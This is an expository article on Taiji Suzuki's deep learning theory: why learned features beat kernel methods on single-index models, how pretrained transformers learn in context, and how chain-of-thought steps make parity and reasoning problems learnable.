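# What Taiji Suzuki's theory says about how large language models acquire capabilities

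## Why learned features need fewer examples than fixed ones

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Through this training, it acquires abilities that no engineer programmed, such as translating a sentence or continuing a pattern that first appears in the user's prompt. Deep learning theorists try to explain why this happens, and how much data it takes, by proving theorems about networks simple enough to analyse.

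Taiji Suzuki is a professor of mathematical informatics at the University of Tokyo and heads the deep learning theory team at the AI centre of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. His work on capabilities is a series of separate papers, most of them with co-authors, connected by a general claim rather than a single unified theory. In the conference tutorial *Mathematical theories of Deep Foundation Models*, Suzuki (2025) argued that good generalization (accuracy on inputs outside the training data) requires compressed representations instead of rote memorization.

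Those representations consist of features. A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input and uses for prediction, and feature learning is training that changes which features the network computes. A kernel method instead uses a large set of features that are fixed before training, and training fits only the weight on each one. A neural network with a frozen, random first layer works the same way.

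Language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on broad data. In-context learning is when a pretrained model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Suzuki's results on transformers build on earlier results about plain two-layer networks, where the advantage of learned features is easiest to see and measure.

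### One hidden direction

The standard test problem is the Gaussian single-index model. Each input x is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, where d is the ambient dimension. The label is y = σ(⟨x, β⟩) plus noise, where β is a vector of length one. The link function σ takes one number, the projection z = ⟨x, β⟩. So the label depends on x only through its component in the direction β, which the learner does not know. Text is very different, but the model lets theorists calculate how many examples a learner needs.

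Three numbers describe how hard a link function is to learn. The first is its polynomial degree, P. The other two depend on the Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on). When z is Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, so every reasonable link function is a weighted sum of these polynomials in exactly one way. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent Q, which is the lowest degree above zero that appears in this sum. The generative exponent g is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels, such as squaring them, can produce.

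In this example, the link function is σ(z) = z³ − 3z and d = 1,000. Its Hermite expansion contains only the third Hermite polynomial, so P = Q = 3. The counts below ignore constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

A cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients. The usual kernel methods treat β like any other direction, so they need enough data to determine an arbitrary cubic. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) explains that polynomials of degree P in d variables fill a space of about d^P dimensions, and that learning one with fixed features takes about d^P examples. For a cubic in 1,000 variables, that is about a billion examples.

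A learner that already knows β only has to fit a curve in one variable, and the number of examples this takes does not grow with d. β itself consists of 1,000 unknown numbers, so about 1,000 examples contain enough information to determine it. At best, then, feature learning could reduce the number of examples needed for this problem from a billion to about a thousand. How much of that reduction does gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, achieve?

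### What one gradient step does

For some link functions, the network starts to learn the direction β immediately. Gradient descent adjusts each neuron's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. At the start of training, for a neuron that switches on when its weighted input is positive, that direction is essentially an average of label times input over the examples that switch it on. The label depends on the input x only through its component along β, so contributions from irrelevant directions largely average out, and the leading term that remains can point along β.

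In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), Ba, Erdogdu, Suzuki and colleagues studied the case where the number of examples, the dimension and the network's width all grow in proportion. They proved that the first update to the first-layer weights is nearly a rank-one matrix, so every neuron moves along almost the same line, which aligns with the linear part of the target. After a small step, the features improve, but a model fitted on them still cannot beat the best linear model. After a step whose size grows with the square root of the width, it can beat a wide range of kernel methods, at least for certain pairs of link function and neuron type. For general targets, Ba and colleagues expect that one step is not enough.

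Damian and colleagues used a different part of the gradient. They subtracted the linear part of the labels, took one step on the first layer, and then trained only the output layer. The useful term in the gradient then comes from the target's average curvature, and separating it from the noise takes about d² examples, whatever the polynomial's degree P. If the target depends on r directions instead of one, the total is about d²r + dr^P, compared with d^P for a kernel. They tested this with d = 10 on a target with quadratic and quartic Hermite parts. The kernel-type models learned only the quadratic part, leaving half of the target's variance unexplained. The network that had taken one gradient step on its first layer learned both parts.

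Neither mechanism helps with z³ − 3z, which is why theorists like the example. The function has no linear correlation with z, and its average curvature is zero because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero. The next term in the gradient points along β, but extracting it in one step takes about d³ examples, no fewer than the kernel needs.

### A long search

Taking more gradient steps reduces the number of examples needed. One-pass gradient descent uses each example for one update and then discards it. A random starting direction in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap with β of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. For a link with information exponent Q, the pull towards β scales with that overlap raised to the power Q − 1, so for the cubic it starts at about 0.001. The pull strengthens as the overlap grows, so progress is very slow for a long time and then suddenly speeds up. Ben Arous and colleagues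 proved that, except in the simplest tasks, this initial search uses almost all of the data. The total is about d^(Q−1) examples, which here is d², or a million. That is a thousand times fewer than the kernel needs but a thousand times more than the information limit.

For a while, a barrier seemed to prevent much better results. With the usual squared error, the gradient depends on the labels only through correlations, meaning averages of the label times some function of the input. Two candidate directions chosen at random again have an overlap of about 0.03, and the labels they would produce under the cubic link have a correlation of about 0.03³, or one in 32,000. Telling such candidates apart by noisy correlations takes about d^(Q/2) examples, here d^1.5 ≈ 32,000. The step from noise level to number of examples is a heuristic, since the underlying theorem allows the noise to be adversarial.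 Researchers often read this bound as a limit on gradient descent itself.

### Why transforming the labels helps

The barrier concerns correlations with y itself, but a learner can transform y first. For the cubic link, the correlation of y with z is E[yz] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. Cubing the labels gives E[y³z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. This lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, so a plain average of y³ times x points along β.

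When z lies between −√3 and √3, the label has the opposite sign to z; outside that range it has the same sign. In the raw average, these two effects cancel exactly. But a label above 2 can only come from z > 2, and a label below −2 only from z < −2. So a learner could avoid the cancellation by discarding every label between −2 and 2, which is about 95% of them, then multiplying each remaining input by the sign of its label and averaging the results. Cubing the labels works similarly but less abruptly, by giving large labels more weight.

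Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, turned this into a general theory and introduced the generative exponent, g. They showed that broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(g/2) examples (and never fewer than order d), and they gave an algorithm that achieves this. Brute-force search over all directions needs only order d examples, but it is too slow to use in practice. For polynomials, g is at most 2. It equals 2 for even functions such as z², where β and −β produce identical labels, and 1 for all others. Damian and colleagues also constructed other smooth link functions with arbitrarily large g. With g = 4 and d = 1,000, an efficient method again needs about a million examples.

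### Using the same batch twice

Work from around 2024 showed that ordinary gradient descent transforms the labels by itself as soon as it uses the same data twice. This matters because the results above would have little bearing on neural networks if someone had to choose the transformation by hand.

Suppose a neuron with activation function s (the curve it applies to its weighted input) starts at zero weights and is updated on one example (x, y) with step size η. Its weights become a multiple of y·x. When it sees the same example again, its weighted input is proportional to η‖x‖²·y, so it contains the label. The second update is therefore y · s′(c·y) · x, where s′ is the slope of the activation function and c is a constant. Expanding s′ in powers gives terms in y², y³ and so on, each multiplied by x. For the cubic link, the y and y² terms average to zero, and the y³ term contributes its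 324 in the direction of β. A fresh example in the second update would not produce these higher powers of its label, because its weighted input would contain the first example's label instead of its own.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on this link function in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. With d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with β, while one-pass descent learned nothing. Their result covers only a fixed number of steps, and some functions, such as the fourth Hermite polynomial, can't be learned within that limit.

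*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) moves from partly finding the direction to learning the whole function. It proves that, for every polynomial link, raising the labels to some power lowers the information exponent to 2 or less, and that taking two gradient steps on each batch lets training use that power. A two-layer network can then learn any single-index polynomial, including even polynomials, from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For general links, it needs about d^(g−1) examples, or d if that is larger. This disproved a published conjecture that gradient descent could not do better than d^(Q/2) examples.

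| Method | Examples needed | Cubic link, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d^P | 1,000,000,000 |
| One-pass gradient descent | d^(Q−1) | 1,000,000 |
| Lower bound for correlation-based methods | d^(Q/2) | about 32,000 |
| Gradient descent with reused batches (polynomial links) | about d | order of 1,000 |
| Information limit | d | about 1,000 |

The fourth row may not be accurate as a literal number. Averaging y³ times x needs roughly 110·d examples before the signal along β matches the noise in all other directions. That is 110,000 here, which is more than the barrier it is supposed to beat. The constant is large because cubing lets a few huge labels dominate the average. A cruder rule, which keeps only the signs of labels beyond ±2, needs about 4·d. The theorem leaves out such constants, and the one in Lee and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial.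 Their bound also contains a term 1/ε⁸, where ε is the target error; at ε = 0.1 that term is a hundred million. The proof also assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, with specially chosen activation functions.

In their experiment, an ordinary network of 1,024 neurons, trained on the same cubic by repeated passes over one batch, reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass training had not begun to find β even with order d² examples. The effect therefore seems real, and the proof seems to overstate how many examples it requires. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows, however, that very noisy labels can prevent an efficient algorithm from learning much of what the data determine, even when the generative exponent is favourable.

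### Uneven functions and scaling laws

*Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (Suzuki, 2018) had reached a similar conclusion about kernels by a different route. It studied functions that are smooth in some places and jagged in others. Deep networks attain the best possible error rate for these functions, while kernel methods, and all other methods whose predictions are linear functions of the training labels, can fall short. Suzuki's 2024 lecture in *Deep Learning Theory* illustrates the reason with step functions that have three jumps. The average of two such functions can have six jumps. A linear method can't take advantage of the three-jump limit because averaging doesn't preserve it, so the method needs enough features to represent all the averages too. Its error falls like 1/√n with n examples, while a deep network's falls like 1/n. With 10,000 examples, those rates give 0.01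 and 0.0001.

Suzuki and Nitanda (2019), in *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, extended the argument to functions that vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The number of examples a deep network needs then depends on an average of the smoothness over directions, and can be almost independent of the nominal dimension. This assumption is less strict than requiring the data to lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. Other groups had already studied that case, but it no longer holds once any noise is added.

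These two papers analyze the network that fits the data best but do not show that training finds it. *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* (2020) shows that it does in one setting, where another network generates the labels and training uses gradient descent with added noise. In that setting too, the trained network beats every linear method in the worst case, especially in high dimension.

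*Feature Learning in Deep Foundation Models* (Suzuki, 2026), a keynote at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, summarizes this as "Feature learning offers better scaling law." A scaling law here is the formula log(error) = −α log n + constant, where n is the number of examples. On a logarithmic plot, it is a straight line with slope −α. Suzuki's 2024 lecture shows where α can come from in a model with fixed features. With M features, noise contributes about M/n to the error, and the part of the target that the features miss contributes about M^(−a), where a measures how quickly that part shrinks as features are added. The best choice of M balances these two errors and gives α = a/(1 + a). Doubling the data then cuts the error by 29% if a = 1 and by 43% if a = 4. When features suit the target, fewer are needed to capture more of it, which amounts to a larger a and a steeper line.

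The keynote presents this alongside the scaling curves that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models in 2020, but the slides do not derive the slope of those curves from the theorems. Feature learning may explain how language models scale, but so far this is only a plausible interpretation of the theory.

According to the same slides, shallow methods do better when data are scarce. A deep network's error can fall faster but start higher. If it were 20/n and a kernel's were 1/√n, the kernel would have the lower error below 400 examples. The single-index model shows one reason. A network gains nothing from feature learning until it finds β, whereas a kernel method learns the linear part of a target first, then the quadratic part, and for many practical problems those may be most of what there is to learn.

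A network that has found the direction can reuse it on new tasks. Damian and colleagues also trained a network on a target with a quadratic part, which reveals the direction after about d² examples, and then gave it a new task along the same direction, the pure cubic. With only its output layer left to train, the network reached some accuracy from a handful of examples, and the number it needed no longer depended on d. A network without the earlier training did no better than a constant guess until it had about d³ examples of the new task. Suzuki and his co-authors later proved similar results for transformers that receive the new task's examples in the prompt.

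## How pretraining lets a model learn from a few examples in its prompt

The network in that last experiment still had to retrain its output layer for the new task. In-context learning changes no weights, so the model has to use the examples as it reads them. In Suzuki and his co-authors' explanation, pretraining on many related tasks gives the model features that all the tasks share, and the examples in the prompt supply the coefficients, which specify how much of each feature the current task needs.

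Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, studied a feedforward layer followed by linear attention, which omits the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. Every task was a different weighted sum of the same nonlinear features. Their proof that the feedforward layer learns these features assumes unlimited tasks and data. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, analyzed the case of finite data and replaced the single layer with a deep network.

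Their analysis balances noise against missed features, as the scaling law in the previous section did, but n is now the number of worked examples in the prompt (the context length). With N features, the error from noise is about N/n and the error from missed features is about N^(−2α/d), where α measures how smooth the target is. With the best choice of N, the squared error falls roughly like n^(−2α/(2α+d)), which is close to the best worst-case rate that any method can achieve. If α = d, a thousand times more examples cut the error by a factor of 100. Pretraining adds another error, which shrinks with more pretraining tasks but not with a longer prompt. The proof assumes that training finds the transformer that best fits the pretraining tasks.

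Suzuki's keynote identifies the ideal in-context learner with the Bayes estimator, a view that also underlies Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. The distribution of pretraining tasks serves as the prior. Given a prompt, the estimator minimizes expected squared error by averaging the predictions of all the tasks that could have produced it, weighting each task by its probability given the examples. If the prior contains only directions in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space, the estimator averages only over directions in that subspace. This describes what a model should compute, but not whether attention layers can compute something similar or whether gradient descent finds the weights for it.

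### Learning the shared subspace

*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) answered both questions for the single-index model. Each task has its own hidden direction β, but all these directions lie in one unknown subspace whose dimension r, the task dimension, is much smaller than d. The link function can also differ between tasks, but its degree must be at most P and its information exponent at least Q. The transformer sees a prompt of labelled examples and a query x, and must predict the query's label.

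Their transformer first passes every input through a feedforward layer and then applies linear attention. Training has two stages:

1. The feedforward weights take one gradient step. Each task pulls a neuron's weights towards directions inside the shared subspace, and with enough tasks the noise outside it averages out. The leading term of the update is the neuron's random starting vector with everything outside the subspace removed.
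2. The feedforward layer stays frozen while the attention weights are fitted, which is a convex problem, so gradient methods can find the best solution.

The proof constructs attention weights that produce this prediction:

f(x) ≈ Σₙ (average over i of hₙ(xᵢ)yᵢ) · hₙ(x)

Each function hₙ is a product of Hermite polynomials in the r coordinates of the subspace, scaled so that its square averages one. These functions are uncorrelated, so the average of hₙ(xᵢ)yᵢ over the prompt estimates the coefficient of hₙ in the target. The model then multiplies each estimate by the value of hₙ at the query and adds the results.

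Suppose that r = 2, the link function is again z³ − 3z, and β has coordinates (0.6, 0.8) within the subspace. The target is then a weighted sum of four basis functions, with coefficients of about 0.53, 1.22, 1.63 and 1.25. A task with another β would have different coefficients but the same basis functions, which the model learned in pretraining.

With r = 10, pretraining reduces the number of degree-three basis functions from about 167 million in the full 1,000 dimensions to 220. All 220 coefficients follow from β, which has only nine free numbers within the subspace, but linear attention estimates each coefficient separately. In effect, it runs a kernel method in r dimensions instead of d.

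The nonlinear layer is essential here. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* that linear attention applied directly to the inputs learns only the linear Hermite part of the target, and the rest acts as extra label noise. Since z³ − 3z has no linear Hermite part, neither a longer prompt nor more varied tasks would help linear attention learn it.

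Oko and colleagues also pretrained a 12-layer GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model architecture) with 22.3 million parameters for 100,000 steps, on link functions with P = 4 and Q = 2. With r = 8, the error curves for d = 16, 32 and 64 overlapped almost completely. With d fixed, the model needed more examples as r rose from 2 to 4 to 8. In a second comparison, with r = 8 and d = 16 or 32, the transformer beat both kernel regression and a two-layer network trained on the prompt alone, both of which got clearly worse as d increased. The paper gives the settings for this comparison as "Q=3 and P=2", but Q cannot exceed P. The two values were probably swapped, since the introduction mentions a degree-3 link.

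These results support the claim that the context length depends on r and hardly on d. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because GPT-2 has softmax attention and many layers and may use a better method than the one in the proof.

### Finding β inside the prompt

*Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method. The method keeps the softmax and puts the feedforward layer after the attention layer, so attention now has to extract β from the prompt before the feedforward layer applies the link function.

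Softmax attention gives each example a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. In this model, the score contains the example's label as well as the similarity between its input and the query. The attention output is

Σᵢ yᵢ · exp(yᵢ/ρ) · exp(xᵢᵀΓx/ρ) / Σᵢ exp(yᵢ/ρ) · exp(xᵢᵀΓx/ρ),

where Γ is the attention matrix and ρ is a constant called the temperature. The numerator contains y·exp(y/ρ) instead of y, so the softmax transforms the labels, as reusing a batch did in the previous section.

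For the cubic link, y·exp(y/ρ) expands to y + y²/ρ + y³/(2ρ²) + …. As before, of these three terms, only the y³ term is correlated with z, and it contributes 324/(2ρ²) = 162/ρ². (The proof clips large labels because the exponential of a cubic in a Gaussian variable has an infinite average.) Nishikawa and colleagues proved that, in general, this transformation lowers the information exponent to the generative exponent g. The attention output is then approximately a constant plus a multiple of (⟨x, β⟩/√r)^g, and the feedforward layer can turn that into the label.

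The model again learns the subspace during pretraining. One gradient step makes Γ approximately proportional to the projection onto that subspace, so the model searches for β in r dimensions. According to Suzuki's keynote, about r^(3g/2) examples in the prompt are then enough, whatever the degree of the link function.

To test this, Nishikawa and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 on the cubic link and measured the shortest prompt that brought the error below a threshold. The required length grew as about d^1.13 to d^1.16, compared with d³ for kernel methods and the d^1.5 barrier for correlation-based methods. Suzuki's slides indicate that these runs used r = d, so pretraining had no smaller subspace to learn. This makes the result more convincing, because the model must have been using the prompt more efficiently than a kernel method could.

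The measured growth is also slower than the theorem guarantees. For the cubic, g = 1 and the proved rate is r^1.5, which equals the correlation barrier r^(Q/2) in r dimensions. For non-even polynomials, the proved rate is below that barrier only when Q is at least 4.

### The bounds in numbers

The table continues the example of z³ − 3z with d = 1,000, now with r = 10. As before, it leaves out constants and logarithms.

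| Learner | Examples in the prompt | Value | Pretraining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, prompt only | d^P | 10⁹ | none |
| Information limit, prompt only | d | 1,000 | none |
| Linear attention, 2024 theorem | r^(4P) | 10¹² | d^(Q+1)·r^Q = 10¹⁵ |
| Linear attention, heuristic rate | r^P | 1,000 | not specified |
| Softmax attention, 2025 theorem | r^(3g/2) | about 32 | r²·d^(Q+2) = 10¹⁷ |

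The 2024 guarantee is a thousand times worse than that of a kernel method with no pretraining. Even with 10¹² examples, the bound on the excess error is only about 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a hundred times more. Much of this requirement comes from the proof. There are about r^P coefficients to estimate, which suggests a context length of around 1,000. The analysis requires r^(2P), or a million, for the constructed attention weights, and moving from those weights to the trained ones raises the figure to r^(4P), or 10¹².

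For this link function and d = 1,000, the 2024 theorem guarantees an improvement over the kernel rate only if r is 5 or less. For it to guarantee beating the information limit for a learner without pretraining, r would have to be 1, and then only the sign of β would remain to be found. The theorem shows that context length need not grow with d, but it guarantees an advantage only when r is extremely small or d is extremely large.

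The 2025 rate is much better and stays below 1,000 examples for r up to about 100. But 32 examples isn't a realistic prediction either. Averaging cubed labels in the previous section took about 110 examples per dimension, which would mean 1,100 here. The exponential weights the labels differently, so that constant doesn't carry over exactly, but one of similar size would cancel the advantage.

The bounds are least realistic for pretraining. The 2024 theorem requires about 10²² worked examples across all tasks, and the 2025 theorem requires 10¹⁷ tasks with 10¹⁷ examples each. Both requirements depend on the information exponent Q, because the pretraining gradient still uses the query's label without transforming it in a helpful way.

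All of these conditions are sufficient for success, but far less data might be enough, as it clearly was for GPT-2. The theorems are therefore useful for identifying which quantities matter and a mechanism that can work, but they can't be used to predict how many examples a real model will need.

### Other architectures and test-time training

The label transformation does not require softmax. The Mamba architecture reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running state, with gates that control how much each new item changes that state. Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, proved that a gate which depends nonlinearly on the label also lowers the information exponent to g. Their context bound is r^(3g) examples, or 1,000 in the running example. The pretraining bound no longer depends on Q, which helps with link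 functions that have a high information exponent, but for the cubic the bound is worse, at about 10²¹ tasks.

In the experiments, with a cubic link, r = 8 and up to 40 examples in the prompt, Mamba and a six-layer GPT-2 performed about equally well, and d made little difference. Both beat a kernel method that had been given the eight relevant coordinates, so knowing the subspace can't fully explain their performance. But the link function was the same in every task, so the pretrained models could learn it in advance and the kernel method could not, which may account for some of the gap. Reducing the pretraining prompts from 64 examples to 16 made GPT-2 much worse, but not Mamba.

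The 2025 softmax theorem also assumes a shared link function. Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, point out that the attention output retains small higher powers of ⟨x, β⟩, which cause an error that a longer prompt does not remove for a given d. They address both problems with test-time training, which updates some of the model's weights on the prompt's examples before it answers. The model first estimates β by training to match the output of its own pretrained attention layer, in which the signal depends on g instead of Q. It then refines the estimate on the true labels and refits the feedforward layer to the new link function. The prompt needs about r^(g+2) examples, again 1,000 here, but with a wide enough network, more examples can now bring the error as close to the noise level as desired.

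Kuwataka and Suzuki tested this on a two-layer GPT-2 with d = r = 4 and a link function that varied between tasks. Test-time training steadily reduced the error as prompts grew longer, while ordinary in-context learning barely improved. The model's small size may be part of the reason, since in-context learning did handle varying link functions in the 12-layer model of Oko and colleagues.

### An independent comparison

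*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares the two ways of ordering the layers on the same tasks. The kernel learner applies fixed nonlinear features before linear attention, while the feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then a learned curve. The tasks don't share a smaller subspace, so context lengths depend on d.

The kernel learner provably acquires the target in stages, and needs a context of order d^k examples to learn the part of degree k. The feature learner begins to learn all the parts at once when the context length reaches order d. In the main example, the linear part makes up three quarters of the target's variance and the quadratic part one quarter. With 4d examples and very large d, the formulas give an error of about 0.44 for the kernel learner and 0.30 for the feature learner. The kernel learner can't get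 its error below 0.25 until the context length approaches d², which is a million examples for d = 1,000.

This supports the distinction between kernel-like and feature-learning attention that Suzuki and his co-authors draw throughout their papers. But it does not test the softmax mechanism, because Gu and colleagues use linear attention and require the link function to have a linear part, which rules out z³ − 3z.

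Their results also show when fixed features are preferable. With d = 32, only 24 different pretraining tasks and 1.2 million training prompts, the kernel learner had an error of 0.037 on tasks it had seen, compared with 0.046 for the feature learner. The kernel learner can store a few tasks more precisely because its attention matrix has about 312,000 entries, while the feature learner's has 1,024. But on new tasks, the kernel learner's error was 0.657, compared with 0.354 for the feature learner. A longer prompt always helps the kernel learner, but it can hurt the feature learner, whose output curve is calibrated to the context length used in training.

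## How written reasoning steps make hard problems learnable

In the tasks so far, some average over the training data pointed towards the relevant directions, at least after a transformation of the labels. Some functions have no such average. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a transformer can learn one of these functions, parity, by gradient descent if the training data include intermediate steps. A chain of thought is a series of such steps that a model writes before its answer.

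### Why gradients fail on parity

In the parity problem, the input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the learner does not know which k. The label therefore depends only on whether the number of −1s among those k bits is even or odd.

Suppose k = 8 and a learner has found seven of the relevant bits. Their product still matches the label y only half the time, because the eighth bit is equally likely to flip the sign or leave it unchanged. Any other incomplete or partly wrong set of bits is equally uninformative, so training can't reward partial progress. Transforming the labels doesn't help either, because y has only two values and every function of it has the form a + by.

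With d = 16 and k = 8, there are 12,870 possible subsets, and the products for any two of them are uncorrelated. A 2017 bound by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that the part of the gradient that depends on the correct subset shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of candidate subsets. With d = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, so this part is less than a billionth of the bound on the model's gradients, and a tiny amount of noise hides it.

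### A tree of two-bit products

Kim and Suzuki split the product into small steps that form a binary tree. In their example with 16 bits, the first step multiplies bits 1 and 4 to produce a new value, x₁₇. Three more steps multiply the other six relevant bits in pairs, two steps multiply the four results in pairs, and the seventh step multiplies the last two values to get the answer. To learn x₁₇, the model only has to find the right pair among 120 possible pairs.

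The transformer has one attention layer, followed by a fixed function φ. If the attention layer puts half its weight on each of two bits, it outputs their average. The function maps an average of 0 to −1 and an average of 1 or −1 to 1, so its output is the product of the two bits. The model therefore only has to learn which positions to attend to.

At the start of training, attention is uniform. The gradient for x₁₇ then contains one term for each pair of earlier values. This term is the average of x₁₇ times both values over the training examples. For the correct pair, the product is 1 in every example. For a wrong pair, its average is about 0.003 with 100,000 examples. Uniform attention gives each pair a weight of only about 1/d², so the correct pair stands out once there are slightly more than d² examples.

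The paper has three main results:

1. Without intermediate labels, even exponentially many examples are not enough. No method that makes a polynomial number of queries to slightly noisy gradients can do noticeably better than always predicting zero.
2. With teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough. Teacher forcing means that the model receives the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one. After training, it generates all the steps itself.
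3. Without teacher forcing, log₂k updates are enough (three for k = 8, five for k = 32), provided that a filter stops bad steps from affecting later ones.

A step that the model has not learned yet averages many bits, gets a result near 0, and outputs roughly −1 whatever the input. The filter uses extra unlabelled inputs to test each level of the tree for such steps, and if it finds one, it blanks out everything that depends on that level. The model then learns one level per update. Kim and Suzuki compare the filter to the self-consistency checks that people use with language models, but it is much weaker, because a step that consistently multiplied the wrong two bits would pass.

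They tested four training methods on 100,000 examples with d = 64. Training directly on the final label did no better than chance for k = 8, 16 and 32, and adding layers did not help. Plain chain-of-thought training, in which the model sees the correct label for each step but builds on its own earlier outputs, solved k = 8 but failed at 16 and 32. Over 350 passes through the data at k = 32, the model's error on the intermediate steps fell substantially, but its final answers never did better than chance. Teacher forcing and the filter each solved all three sizes.

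These failures are an example of a more general problem. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, proved that errors along a chain can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to mistakes in earlier ones. In the trained parity model they stay bounded because φ is flat around the values the model needs, which shrinks small errors at each step. Nothing similar automatically corrects a false statement in a written argument. With the curve from the experiments, an average that is off by 0.05 gives a product that is off by 0.01, and if the next average is off by 0.01, the next product is off by only 0.0004.

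### How far the parity result goes

Parity is easy for other kinds of algorithm. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, each example gives a linear equation about the unknown subset, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations with about d examples and d³ operations, or about 260,000 operations for d = 64. The hardness result applies to methods that use only noisy gradients averaged over examples, where the noise may be adversarial.

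The theorem also needs exponentially many examples to prove an exponential gap. With fewer examples, wrong subsets correlate slightly with the correct one by chance, and the proof rules out much less. For d = 64 and d¹² examples (about 5 × 10²¹), the bound only excludes methods that use fewer than about d^(1/4) gradient queries, or roughly three, while the model with teacher forcing needs one. At realistic data sizes, the experiment is therefore better evidence of a large practical difference than the theorem is.

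A stronger assumption is that the training data includes labels for the intermediate steps. Whoever labels x₁₇ must already know to combine bits 1 and 4, so these labels reveal the hidden subset one pair at a time. The model also starts with the two-bit operation built in. The theorem therefore explains how a model can learn from worked solutions but leaves open how it could discover them.

A transformer with the right weights can compute parity in a single pass, so here the written steps help only with learning. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar training guarantee for problems that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve without written steps, assuming a widely held conjecture is true. One example is tracking one of five items through a sequence of permutations. A one-layer transformer learns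 to do this for short sequences. Training on its own solutions then lets it handle sequences twice as long, and repeating this extends the length further.

For parity, the model can stop writing the steps once it has learned from them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, used a transformer with log₂k layers. The first stage of training shows every step. Each later stage blanks out one more level of the tree, and another layer learns to work from the values that the layers below have computed internally. In their experiment, with 16 relevant bits out of 30, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy after four stages, giving the answer in one pass instead of writing 15 steps. The number of training examples remains polynomial, as with written steps. But the researchers used the tree to decide which positions each layer updates and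 what it can attend to, so the model did not have to learn how to divide the computation among its layers.

### Finding the hard steps

When nobody supplies the steps, a model has to find them by trial and error. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Suzuki co-authored, represents reasoning as a random walk. Each state is a statement, such as a line in a proof, and each move is a reasoning step. The states form K clusters of about M states each. Moves within a cluster are easy, like rearranging an equation, while moves between clusters are hard, like applying the right theorem. The hard moves are available only from certain states, and even there the model makes them with a small probability of about ε.

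The walk spends about 1/M of its time in each state, so leaving a cluster takes about M/ε steps. A problem that requires about K hard moves therefore takes about KM/ε steps. With K = 10, M = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁷, that is 10¹⁰ steps. Increasing ε to 10⁻⁵ reduces the total to 10⁸.

Some unlikely moves stay within a cluster, so the model can't simply make all unlikely moves more common. The search algorithm starts several walks from the same state and runs them long enough to map the cluster. It then waits for each walk to leave the mapped area and records the move it left by. Finding all the hard moves takes about as long as solving one problem without search. In this example, solving ten problems without search would take 10¹¹ steps. Searching first would take 10¹⁰ steps, and solving the ten problems would then take another 10⁹ steps.

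Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce rewarded outputs more often. Here, the rewarded outputs are the hard moves that the search recorded. Kim and colleagues proved that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, can raise ε almost to the highest value their theorem covers, about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in this example. The other probabilities hardly change.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, goes further. The small model keeps one state per cluster, so its table of transition probabilities has 100 entries instead of a million. It needs only about K moves, or ten here, to get from one cluster to another. But it produces only an outline, so the original model still has to fill in the easy steps.

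The paper also proves that searching only near the current solution can be insufficient. In this version of the task, each hard move changes a hidden value, for example from true to false, and the learner must report the final value. A hard move can look exactly like a rare move within a cluster unless the learner explores the whole cluster. Gradient-based methods that use only information from near the path therefore need a number of queries that grows exponentially with K. As with parity, the proof relies on there being many possible answers that are uncorrelated with one another.

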